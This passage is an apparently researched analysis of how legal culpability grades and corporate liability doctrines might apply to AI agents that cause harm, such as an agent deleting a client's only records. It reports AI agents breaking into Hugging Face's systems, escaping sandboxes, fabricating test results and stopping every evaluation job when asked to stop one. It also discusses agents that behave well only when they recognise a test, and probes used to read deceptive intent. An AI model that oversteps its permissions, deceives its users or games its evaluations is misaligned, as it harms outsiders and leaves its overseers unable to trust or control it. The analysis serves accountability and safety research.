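Readings also depend on what the subject has seen. Hollinsworth's probe had an AUC of only 0.63 on a model trained to give bad answers to math questions and deny it, but 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model doing this. This result somewhat resembles the one for the volunteers whose scans were readable only after they had seen the search risk. In both cases, a failed reading may mean that the subject did not have the relevant state at that moment.

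Reading a state of mind from a brain or from a model's internals leaves the same value judgment to be made. If a perfect probe showed that an agent estimated a 2 percent chance of destroying the records, someone would still have to decide whether freeing disk space justified that risk.

### What a probe for knowledge or purpose would have to show

A deception probe does not measure the Model Penal Code's grades of culpability, because an agent can destroy records purposely and report it honestly, or lie about a harmless deletion. Hollinsworth and colleagues left deceptive intent out of their definition, so even their best results don't show that a probe can detect purpose.

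A probe for knowledge would have to track what the agent expects. Its score should rise as the agent finds stronger evidence that no backup exists, and should distinguish near certainty from a 50 percent risk, which the brain classifier could not reliably do. The score should stay low when the agent reads a story about lost records, or when a warning is in the agent's input but has no effect on it. The probe should also work on tasks and wordings it was not trained on.

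Purpose is harder to identify, because an agent that wants the records gone and an agent that only wants the disk space may both be certain that the records will be lost. Researchers could label such agents by backing up the records and seeing which agent still deletes the folder. They could then test whether a probe distinguishes the two in new situations, before either has acted. However, the behavioral test might have identified a habit rather than a purpose.

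The strongest evidence would come from changing the suspected state and watching what the agent does. Just before the command, researchers could replace the pattern for "this is the only copy" with the one for "there is a backup", without altering any text. The destructive agent should then leave the folder alone, because deleting it would no longer destroy the records. A careful agent that had been holding back should now delete it. The agent that knew about the loss and didn't care would delete the folder either way, so researchers would need to check something else, such as whether it now tells the client that the records are recoverable. To test for purpose, they could weaken the pattern thought to represent the aim of destroying the records. The destructive agent should stop but still be able to delete an old log when asked. A random change of the same size should not have this effect.

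Experiments with the Jacobian lens show that this kind of test is possible. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked a model's unspoken words, the model still talked normally but lost its more complex abilities. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in its activations. Removing the activation patterns for those words undid most of the improvement.

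Such an experiment shows what a pattern can do, but not what it did in a particular run. A large enough artificial change might put a model into a state it would never reach on its own. To grade the agent that deleted the folder, an investigator would also have to find the pattern in the original run, before the command, at a level rarely seen when the same agent deletes something harmless.

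## Corporations, and systems made of many agents

Courts often find that a company knew or intended something, even though it has no brain or activations to examine. They use rules of attribution, which treat the acts and thoughts of certain people, or the way the business runs, as the company's own. These rules could also help in grading misconduct by AI systems in which several agents share a job, since the facts that determine the grade may be spread across those agents.

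Suppose the company with the full disk uses three subagents. The checker searches the backups and finds no other copy of the client's folder. The scheduler adds the folder to its list of folders to delete. The cleaner runs the command. The checker's finding never reaches the other two, so the client loses the records even though no subagent knew both that the folder had no copy and that it was about to be deleted.

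### One guilty employee

American federal courts usually attribute crimes to companies through *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". If an employee commits a crime while doing his job, and at least partly to benefit the company, the company is guilty too. The Supreme Court accepted the rule in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railroad whose assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The employee can be junior and may be disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it paid toward a campaign to attract conventions. His manager had told him not to, but the appeals court still upheld the company's conviction.

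The law attributes an employee's state of mind to the company, so at least one employee must have the entire state of mind that the offense requires. If each employee has only part of the required knowledge, the law has no complete state of mind to attribute to the company.

English judges were stricter about whose state of mind counts as the company's. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced-price packets and put full-price ones on the shelf. A customer paid a shilling too much because the shop manager had not checked. Tesco had a defense if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords held that the manager was another person. Under this rule, called the identification doctrine, the law attributes to a company only the state of mind of the people who direct it, such as its board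 and managing director.

The identification doctrine works for a family firm whose owner makes every decision. Large companies are rarely convicted under it because their directors seldom handle the details, and it gives directors a reason to avoid learning them. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port in 1987 with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. A judge later directed the jury to acquit the operating company of manslaughter because prosecutors could not establish the offense against any of its senior people.

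Parliament relaxed the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since December of that year, a company has been guilty of fraud, bribery or another listed economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within his authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the business, whatever his title. In 2025 ministers introduced a bill to extend the rule to other crimes. The reform lets courts attribute the crimes of more people to the company, but one of those people must still have the entire guilty mind.

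### Adding up what employees know

*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading case for combining employees' knowledge. American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, "the bank knows them all". The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies split knowledge among their employees and should not escape liability just because no single employee had all of it.

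The offense also required willfulness, and the court found evidence of it in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. The case is therefore weak authority for convicting a company whose employees merely failed to talk to one another. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. It objected that prosecutors or plaintiffs could combine pieces of innocent knowledge from people who had never been in contact.

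### Culture and systems

Australia's federal Criminal Code attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorized or permitted the offense. Prosecutors can prove authorization or permission through the board, a senior manager or the corporate culture, which the Code defines as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice within the company or the relevant part of it. To rely on culture, they can show either that it encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. For negligence, a court can add together the conduct of any number of employees.

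These provisions can apply to a company that forbids conduct in its handbook but rewards it with bonuses. However, prosecutors have rarely used them, and a generally careless culture is weak evidence that a company knew a particular fact.

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes a theory of systems intentionality, under which a company shows its intentions through the systems it adopts and keeps, and knows whatever must be known for those systems to work. Suppose a bank's billing program keeps charging customers whom the bank has recorded as dead. Even if no clerk meant to take money from the dead, the bank intends the charges under this theory if it designed the program to make them or left it running once the pattern was plain. The theory is much less useful when the harm comes from a single departure from how the company normally works.

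The High Court of Australia took a similar approach in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online courses to students who paid with government loans. Some recruiters signed up people who were unsuitable or did not understand the debt, so the college phoned new students to check and, before the debt fell due, withdrew those who showed no sign of studying. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards, and its revenue rose. The court upheld a finding that the college had engaged in an unconscionable "system of conduct". Justice Edelman in particular drew on Bant's work. But the consumer statute refers to systems of conduct, and the case was civil, so the decision does not establish Bant's theory as a general test of criminal intent.

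### Comparing the verdicts

The table applies each rule to the three subagents, as if the AI system were a company and the subagents its staff.

| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Did the system know the client would lose the records? |
|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | Any one subagent doing its job | No, because none had both facts |
| Identification | The agent in charge of the whole job | No, unless both facts had reached it |
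| Senior managers | An agent in charge of a substantial part of the job | No, for the same reason |
| Collective knowledge | All the subagents, added together | Yes |
| Corporate culture | The system's rules and working habits | Only if they encouraged or tolerated destroying last copies |
| Systems intentionality | The workflow as a whole | Probably not, unless the workflow was built or kept to delete last copies |

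An engineer should be wary of the "yes", because this system might have stopped if the checker's finding had reached the cleaner, whereas a single agent that had both facts and deleted the folder anyway would probably do it again. An investigator can test this by copying the finding into the cleaner's input and rerunning the job. If the cleaner stops, the fault was in how the system passes on information. Negligence is then the natural grade, and the Australian Code's rule about adding up conduct would support it. If the cleaner still deletes the folder, better communication would not have saved the records.

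Investigators also have an advantage over a court in these cases, because a multi-agent system usually keeps a record of its messages, and they can use it to establish which facts reached which subagent. Nobody can reconstruct everything one bank employee told another. Shared storage makes the investigator's task harder. When agents use a common message board, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, every fact posted there is available to all of them, although many may never read it. Running on the same model doesn't give subagents the same knowledge either, since they share what the model learned in training but not what each has read since.

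It also matters who designed the workflow. If company staff wrote the subagents' roles and decided what the subagents could tell one another, Bant's theory mainly helps to grade the company. If the agents divided up the work themselves, the workflow is better evidence about the agents.

All the verdicts change if one subagent has both facts and gets another to act for it. Criminal law calls someone used this way an innocent agent, like a postman who unknowingly delivers a poisoned parcel, and holds the person who used them responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents that hire people through online labor platforms to do the physical parts of a crime without telling them what the work is for. An agent has already used one such platform to ask for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona. If that errand were part of a robbery, the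 person hired might be innocent and the agent would have the plan. Since current law doesn't recognize a guilty mind in the agent, Krook argues that there may be nobody to convict.

### A view that most members reject

A group can form a view by voting as well as by adding up facts. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analyze a paradox that arises when members vote on connected questions. Suppose three reviewing agents must decide whether deleting the folder would harm the client. They agree that it would if and only if the folder is the only copy and the client still needs it.

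| | Only copy? | Client still needs it? | Deletion harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. If the system votes on the two underlying questions and derives the conclusion from the results, the answer is that deletion would be harmful, although two of its three members reject that view. If it votes directly on the conclusion, the answer is that deletion is harmless. Voting on three underlying questions can even produce a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it lets members hold any consistent opinions, gives every member equal weight, settles every question and treats all questions alike.

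They conclude that a group must sometimes hold views of its own to stay consistent. Grading depends on the procedure the system actually used. If it worked out that deletion would be harmful, recorded the result and deleted the folder anyway, it is reasonable to say the system knew, even though reviewers B and C each thought otherwise. The checker, the scheduler and the cleaner had no procedure for combining what they knew, so their separate facts never became a view of the whole system. *Bank of New England* does not distinguish between these two situations.

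### Operational agency

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a framework for harms to which people and several AI systems have contributed. In one hypothetical, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches a team of ScraperBots that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user can say that he asked only for a report and could not supervise the copying, and the developer can say that its product has many lawful uses.

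Mukherjee and Chang propose that a court treat an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then draw a causal graph linking the AI systems to their developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users, and use it to divide the blame among the humans and companies. The framework is a legal fiction that does not give the AI personhood. Mukherjee and Chang compare it to older fictions such as the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage. Creditors could recover a debt from the master in full if he had ordered the deal, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund.

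The graph is the most useful part for a system of many agents. A graph of the three subagents would have no arrow from the checker to the cleaner, and an investigator could ask who left it out. The proxies are less reliable as measures of the system's own state of mind. Goal-directedness doesn't distinguish an agent trying to get rid of the records from one trying only to free disk space. A system can be very good at prediction and still not foresee a particular loss; the checker didn't foresee this one because it never saw the list. Safety architecture mostly reflects how much care the designers took. These limits matter less for Mukherjee and Chang, who want evidence of human fault, than they would for someone grading the system itself.

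### The firm and the hacking statute

The intrusions of 2026 have made the question of how to treat the firm behind an agent more urgent. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking the reports on OpenAI's incidents and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). He said the result would read "like a criminal indictment" that included the defendant's confession.

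If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, *respondeat superior* would have attributed his guilt to the company. In the Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, law professor Gabriel Weil writes that OpenAI would be liable for an employee's break-in but that the law treats an AI agent's very differently. Another law professor, Matthew Tokson, doubts that courts are ready to find criminal intent in anything that isn't human. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that a leading summary of American agency law classes a computer program as its user's instrument. That helps people who sue, since a company can't claim that its tool was acting for its own purposes, but it doesn't help a prosecutor who has to prove intent, because an instrument has no state of mind to attribute to its owner.

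The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires intent for most of its offenses. A legal note on Mondaq (2026) lists the main ones, including intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information, and knowingly sending code that intentionally causes damage. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is reported to have told an agent to attack an outsider. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not be looking at a charge under the act as it stands.

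The Mondaq note suggests that one recklessness provision could apply to a company that tests a highly capable hacking model with the safeguards off and a partial connection to the internet. But the provision punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Under element analysis, recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access, and a firm that recklessly let its agents out has not intentionally accessed anyone's computer.

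The Mondaq note also cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of the student who released an early internet worm. The worm did more damage than he expected, but the court held that he only had to intend the unauthorized access, not the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a civil claim over a software update that allegedly damaged a car's system. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche sent its update on purpose. A laboratory that tries and fails to keep its agents in an isolated environment, by contrast, does not intend them to reach outside systems.

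### Does repetition supply knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. After a second, third or fourth incident, he says, a company that has another one has acted at least knowingly. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says more narrowly that, in civil suits, it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that an incident was foreseeable once incidents have begun to happen.

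Kajunju's argument depends on what the company is supposed to know. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. If it repeated all those runs under the same conditions, and the runs were independent, the probability of at least one more break-in would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^141,006 ≈ 99.8 percent

The company would be practically certain that some run would end in a break-in, even though any given run would almost certainly be harmless. Similarly, a builder can be nearly sure that someone will die during a huge construction project, but courts don't treat the death as a knowing killing. Recklessness is a better description if the company could have reduced the risk at reasonable cost. The calculation also assumes that the conditions behind the old rate haven't changed. A laboratory can dispute that if it has since blocked internet access, but has a much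 weaker excuse if it has changed nothing.

Even knowledge might not satisfy the hacking statute. In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the statute to make clear that it was targeting deliberate intruders, not mistaken or careless ones. Calo doubts that criminal charges would succeed and says a company would at least have to be reckless. But he describes recklessness as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur, which is close to the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge. Under the Code's definition of recklessness, awareness of a much smaller risk could be enough.

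Ohm told the senators that criminal law has a place but the need to prove intent could limit it, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He recommended consumer-protection law and ordinary civil suits, and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. A nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

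### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. According to the government technology outlet MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss. A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offenses. Murphy said that the heads of large AI companies could face prison.

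The bill has not become law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as introduced, but most other accounts say only that the senators announced it. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it among the proposals the next Congress might take up. Unless the current Congress passes the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), is a separate bill about agents' access to online platforms.

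The provision on developers would close the gap in the hacking statute, because prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the access. However, "had reason to know" is a negligence standard, and the Model Penal Code treats negligence as an exceptional basis for criminal liability. Kajunju's argument fits this provision far better than it fits the present law, because the provision concerns what the agent can do. After one break-in, a developer can hardly deny having reason to know that its agent is capable of another.

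The word "recklessly" is more puzzling, since in MeriTalk's summary it describes the agent. But Hawley, in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, wrote of companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion" and users who deploy them "in a reckless way". If the statute means the agent's own recklessness in the ordinary sense, a court would have to decide whether the agent was aware of the risk and disregarded it. Prosecutors would need evidence such as the agent's chain of thought or reruns with the stakes changed, and an operator could defend himself by showing that his agent had never noticed the danger. Operators would therefore be safer with agents that were worse at noticing risks. Congress could avoid this by applying the word to the operator, who would be guilty if he knew there was a serious risk that his agent would break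 into someone's computer and ran it anyway.

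## Offenses that need no guilty mind

Lawmakers can avoid arguments about whose recklessness counts by creating strict liability offenses. Most of these protect public health and safety, so lawyers call them public welfare offenses.

### From adulterated tobacco to infested warehouses

In 1814 an English court held that a seller of impure food was guilty only if he knew about the impurities. In 1846 another court penalized a man for possessing adulterated tobacco, though he had no reason to suspect it was adulterated. One of the judges, Baron Parke, said officers would very rarely be able to prove knowledge.

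In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the spread of offenses that need no guilty mind to powerful machines, fast traffic, crowded cities and goods sold far from where they were made, which made carelessness more dangerous. The penalties were usually small, a conviction did little damage to the offender's reputation, and the person in charge could usually have prevented the violation with reasonable care. The legal scholar Francis Sayre had sorted the cases into eight groups, including sales of liquor, impure food and narcotics, mislabeled goods, nuisances and traffic violations.

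The leading American case is *United States v. Balint* (1922). The defendants had sold derivatives of opium and coca without the required order form. The indictment did not allege that they knew what the drugs were, and the Court held that it did not have to. It reasoned that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had made sellers find out "at [their] peril" what they were selling.

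Later cases extended this risk to managers. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a drug company president's conviction for shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, although there was no proof that he knew about the shipments. It reasoned that he could at least have informed himself, while the public was helpless. *United States v. Park* (1975) involved the chief executive of a food chain with 36,000 employees. He had left sanitation to subordinates, but after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, a jury convicted him on five counts and the judge fined him $50 for each. The Court upheld the convictions because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. A manager who was "powerless" to do so would have a defense.

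### How courts limit these offenses

Morissette, a scrap collector, was hunting on an Air Force bombing range when he found rusting practice bombs. He took three tons of casings in broad daylight and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge would not let the jury consider this, and the jury convicted him of stealing government property. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Theft is an ancient crime that carries a serious stigma, so the justices refused to assume that Congress had dropped the requirement of intent merely because the statute did not mention it.

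*Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a rifle that someone had modified to fire automatically. Staples said it had never done so while he owned it. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically, since Americans have long owned guns lawfully and the offense carried up to ten years in prison. The Court added that even in cases like *Balint*, the defendant must know that he is dealing with something dangerous. For example, someone who ships acid thinking it is distilled water would not be guilty of shipping acid without the right papers.

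English judges have set similar limits. Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, rented out rooms in a farmhouse near Oxford and visited occasionally to collect the rent. Her tenants smoked cannabis there without her knowledge, and magistrates fined her £25 for being "concerned in the management" of premises used for that purpose. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords quashed the conviction and held that every offense requires mens rea unless there is reason to think Parliament intended otherwise.

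### Proving due care

The Supreme Court of Canada found a compromise in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city had hired a contractor to dispose of its refuse, and the contractor's dump polluted two streams. The Court placed the pollution offense in a new middle category, where the prosecution has to prove only the prohibited act, but the accused escapes conviction by showing that he probably took all reasonable care. An employer must show that it had a proper system for preventing the offense and took reasonable steps to make it work. The city had offered no such evidence, so the Court ordered a new trial.

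Canadian lawyers use "strict liability" only for this middle category. They call an offense "absolute liability" if even perfect care is no defense.

The compromise depends on judges fairly assessing what care was reasonable at the time. *The Due Diligence Defence*, a Canadian law review article, criticizes recent decisions for relying on hindsight. An investigator who knows that an AI agent destroyed the only copy of a client's records could make the same mistake, because the check the agent skipped will now look obvious.

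### Is punishment without fault ever fair?

Justice Murphy dissented in *Dotterweich* because he thought guilt was personal, and the company's president had neither taken part in the shipments nor known about them. Sayre warned that substantial punishment of blameless people "would so outrage the feelings of the community as to nullify its own enforcement". A more practical objection is that the threat of a fine cannot make someone more careful if he already takes every reasonable precaution.

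Defenders reply that courts are not very good at identifying every reasonable precaution. A food company may know of a cheap way to keep rats out that no prosecutor would think of, and strict liability gives the company a reason to use it. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom added in 1960 that such laws may keep people who doubt their own ability out of dangerous businesses.

Supporters also point to the small penalties, but a fine small enough to be fair to a blameless person may be too small to change a large company's behavior. A congressional committee complained in the 1930s that some manufacturers treated the fines for bad food and drugs as a license fee. And not all the penalties are small, since the offense in *Balint* carried up to five years in prison. The Canadian defense largely resolves the objection about fairness, though an honest defendant who kept poor records may still lose.

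### Rules that look only at what an agent did

A company can write similar rules for its AI agents. A fixed prohibition might bar an agent from ever deleting the only copy of a client's records. A permission boundary would list the only folders the agent may change. An error-rate limit could allow the agent to destroy an only copy in at most one of every 10,000 deletions.

The table compares a fixed prohibition with the Canadian approach and the Model Penal Code's grades.

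| The agent that deletes the only copy | Fixed prohibition | Prohibition with a due-care defense | Grade as to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the records gone | Violation | Violation | Purpose |
| Wants the space and knows the records will be lost | Violation | Violation | Knowledge |
| Notices a serious risk and doesn't check | Violation | Violation | Recklessness |
| Never thinks about backups | Violation | Violation | Negligence |
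| Checks properly, but a forged log shows a backup | Violation | No violation | No fault |

The fixed prohibition is much easier to apply, because an investigator needs only the command and an inventory of the backups, and doesn't have to decide whether the chain of thought was honest. If Anthropic had judged the three break-ins only by whether the models had attacked a real outsider, it would not have needed to revise its view of how reasonable the models' beliefs were.

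Under such a rule, an agent also gains nothing by looking innocent, because a well-meaning reason doesn't change its score. The agent could still gain by hiding the deletion itself, so the company has to keep the logs where the agent can't alter them.

The main drawback is that the first and last rows of the table get the same result. An engineer who treats those two cases alike will probably fix the wrong thing, because the agent that meant to destroy the records may look for another way to do it, while a more secure log may be all the misled agent needs.

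An error-rate limit can hide the difference completely. Suppose two agents each delete 100,000 folders for 100 equally large clients, and each destroys five only copies. Both are well within the limit of one in 10,000. The first agent's losses are scattered, but all five of the second's belong to the same client. If the losses were random, the chance of all five falling on one client would be

(1/100)⁴ = 1 in 100 million

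The second agent needs investigating. It may be targeting that client, or the client's folders may have confusing names. An engineer who looks only at the total would miss this.

The limit is also only as good as the test behind it. An agent that never destroys an only copy in 30,000 test deletions has shown, with about 95 percent confidence, that its rate under those conditions is below one in 10,000. But suppose an agent deletes one in fifty of the only copies it comes across. If 0.5 percent of the test folders have no backup, its loss rate is

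0.005 × 0.02 = 1 in 10,000

If a customer had no backup for 5 percent of its folders, the same agent would destroy ten times as many. An agent that recognizes tests could behave well enough to pass them and then do far worse in real use.

Adding a due-care defense avoids some of these problems. The company would have to produce a log showing that the agent searched the backups before it deleted the folder, and a good excuse in the chain of thought would not be enough. The minimum knowledge requirement in *Staples* would also help. An agent that ran a deletion script named "status check", with no sign that it could delete anything, would lack that knowledge, like the man who thinks his acid is water.

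### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do. If liability depended on intention, people could escape it by having a program do the harmful act. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge AI agents by their conduct, using objective standards. In practice, this means holding the people who design, deploy and use the agents to those standards.

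Libel is one of Ayres and Balkin's examples. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule protects people's freedom to join public debate without being frightened into silence. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no such freedom to protect, and they would treat a false and damaging answer more like a defective product. The developer would have a duty to take steps such as installing filters. But people use these programs to discuss politicians, and a developer worried about lawsuits might filter out true criticism as well.

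Strict liability is only one kind of objective standard. The agent misled by the forged log would meet a standard of reasonable care, as in negligence, because a careful person would have done the same, but under strict liability its care would not matter. Ayres and Balkin's list of objective standards includes both, as well as a presumption about intended consequences much like the one Parliament abolished after *DPP v Smith*.

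Some wrongs can't be identified without asking about intent. A seller who says a car has never been in a crash commits fraud if he knows that it has, but not if he honestly believes what he says. Spoofing depends on whether the trader planned, when he placed an order, to cancel it before it was filled. An attempt that harms nobody may look just like an accident. If an agent tells a client that a backup exists when it doesn't, the words alone don't show whether it was mistaken or lying.

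Lawmakers can prohibit false statements without requiring proof of intent to deceive. The company president in *Dotterweich* was guilty of shipping misbranded drugs whether or not he meant to deceive anyone. But a misbranding rule works because a label contains only a few claims, which an inspector can check. An agent penalized for every false sentence might qualify everything it said until it was useless. Similarly, a ban on cancelling orders would stop spoofing, but it would also stop much honest trading. Graders who need to know whether an agent deceives people therefore still need evidence of what it believed and was trying to achieve.

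### Keepers of wild animals

Gabriel Weil proposes making AI developers pay for harm in civil lawsuits even if they were careful. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, he notes that someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a neighbor, however strong the cage was. American courts apply the same rule to blasting with explosives and other activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care. Weil thinks frontier AI development is one of these activities. OpenAI had trained its models to follow rules against such conduct and had tried to isolate the test, so Hugging Face might struggle to prove that OpenAI was careless.

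Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would reduce the chance of a $150 million break-in from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents an expected loss of $1.5 million, so a developer that must pay for any break-in will buy it. Under a negligence rule, the developer might skip the safeguard if it expects that no court will work out that it was worth buying. But if the developer could pay at most $50 million, the safeguard would save it only $500,000, and the developer would not buy it even under strict liability. For this reason Weil would require developers to carry insurance. Where a possible disaster is too large to insure, he would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that risked such a disaster.

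The comparison with tigers has weaknesses. American courts are reluctant to apply the rule for dangerous activities to anything in common use, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The argument is stronger for testing hacking agents with their safeguards reduced, which few companies do. Developers could also withhold useful models, because they would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

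*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum post, would extend no-fault liability to criminal law and treat the company as if it had done whatever its AI did. One commenter replied that an owner should pay the medical bills if his dog bites someone, but that treating him as if he had bitten the victim on purpose would be "deranged". Another objected that AI is a machine and the law does not generally impose strict liability when machines malfunction. A third defended no-fault liability, arguing that a negligence rule can discourage companies from looking for risks, since what they find could later prove they were careless.

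These proposals still raise some questions about the system's state of mind. The forum post proposes checking whether the AI had intent wherever an offense requires it. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would apply when an AI system does something for which a human would be liable in a civil suit. If the system made a false statement to a customer, a court might have to decide whether to compare the system to a human who lied or one who made an honest mistake.

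The EU AI Act requires fault for fines on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine a provider only if it finds that the provider "intentionally or negligently" infringed the relevant rules, withheld information, refused access for an evaluation or failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

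The fault need not be great. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about fines under EU data protection law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking. Article 101 and Weil's proposal also cover different situations. A provider that negligently gave the Commission misleading information could be fined under Article 101 even if its model had harmed nobody. If the model broke into another company's servers even though its provider had fulfilled every duty under the Act, the provider would owe no fine under Article 101 but would have to pay for the damage under Weil's rule.

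## Whether the grades suit AI failures

AI researchers already classify failures, though usually by what would prevent them and not by how culpable the system was. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, and they divide the risks into four areas:

- Misuse: a user deliberately has the system do something harmful.
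- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving a convincing answer that it knows is wrong.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way several people, organizations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

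Shah and colleagues point out that the areas overlap and don't cover every case. They separate misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew, as a criminal lawyer might, but they draw one line where the Model Penal Code draws three. An agent that sees a 2 percent chance of destroying a client's only records, and deletes the folder anyway, does not know that the records will be lost. On a plain reading it has made a mistake, just like an agent that never thought about backups. (Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, so they might classify the first agent differently.)

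The distinction matters because the proposed remedies for mistakes include making the system more capable. That should help with an agent that overlooks backups, but it may do nothing about one that notices the risk and doesn't care. The other remedies are automatic checks on the system's actions, gradual deployment and keeping the system away from situations with extreme stakes, and these could help with both.

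### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Eighteen came from METR's tests of what agents can do, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's system cards) and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR left out cases from tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

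METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. The scores depend mainly on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent, so they measure how hard the agent is to control. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the finer scoring, although the same model was the agent in seven of the incidents.

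METR includes only deliberate overstepping, so nearly all its cases involve knowledge of one circumstance, the lack of permission. The agent's state of mind about the harm is a separate question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the incidents include fabricated results and escapes from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run agents. An agent that invents a test result to get credit for a task needs someone to believe it, so misleading that person is a means to its end and the grade is purpose. An agent that leaves its sandbox to fetch a missing tool crosses the boundary on purpose but doesn't need to hurt anybody, and it may have known about, risked or overlooked the damage to outsiders.

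Thirteen of the incidents involve Mythos Preview, the model that took down every evaluation job when asked to stop one. It was reckless if it realized that its command might affect other people's jobs. If it thought the command applied to a single job, it was at most negligent, on the ground that it had been explicitly warned to be careful. An engineer could reduce both faults by limiting what the command can reach, but only recklessness suggests that the model needs to learn to give other people's work more weight.

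### Matching the response to the grade

The table gives a starting point for responding to each grade.

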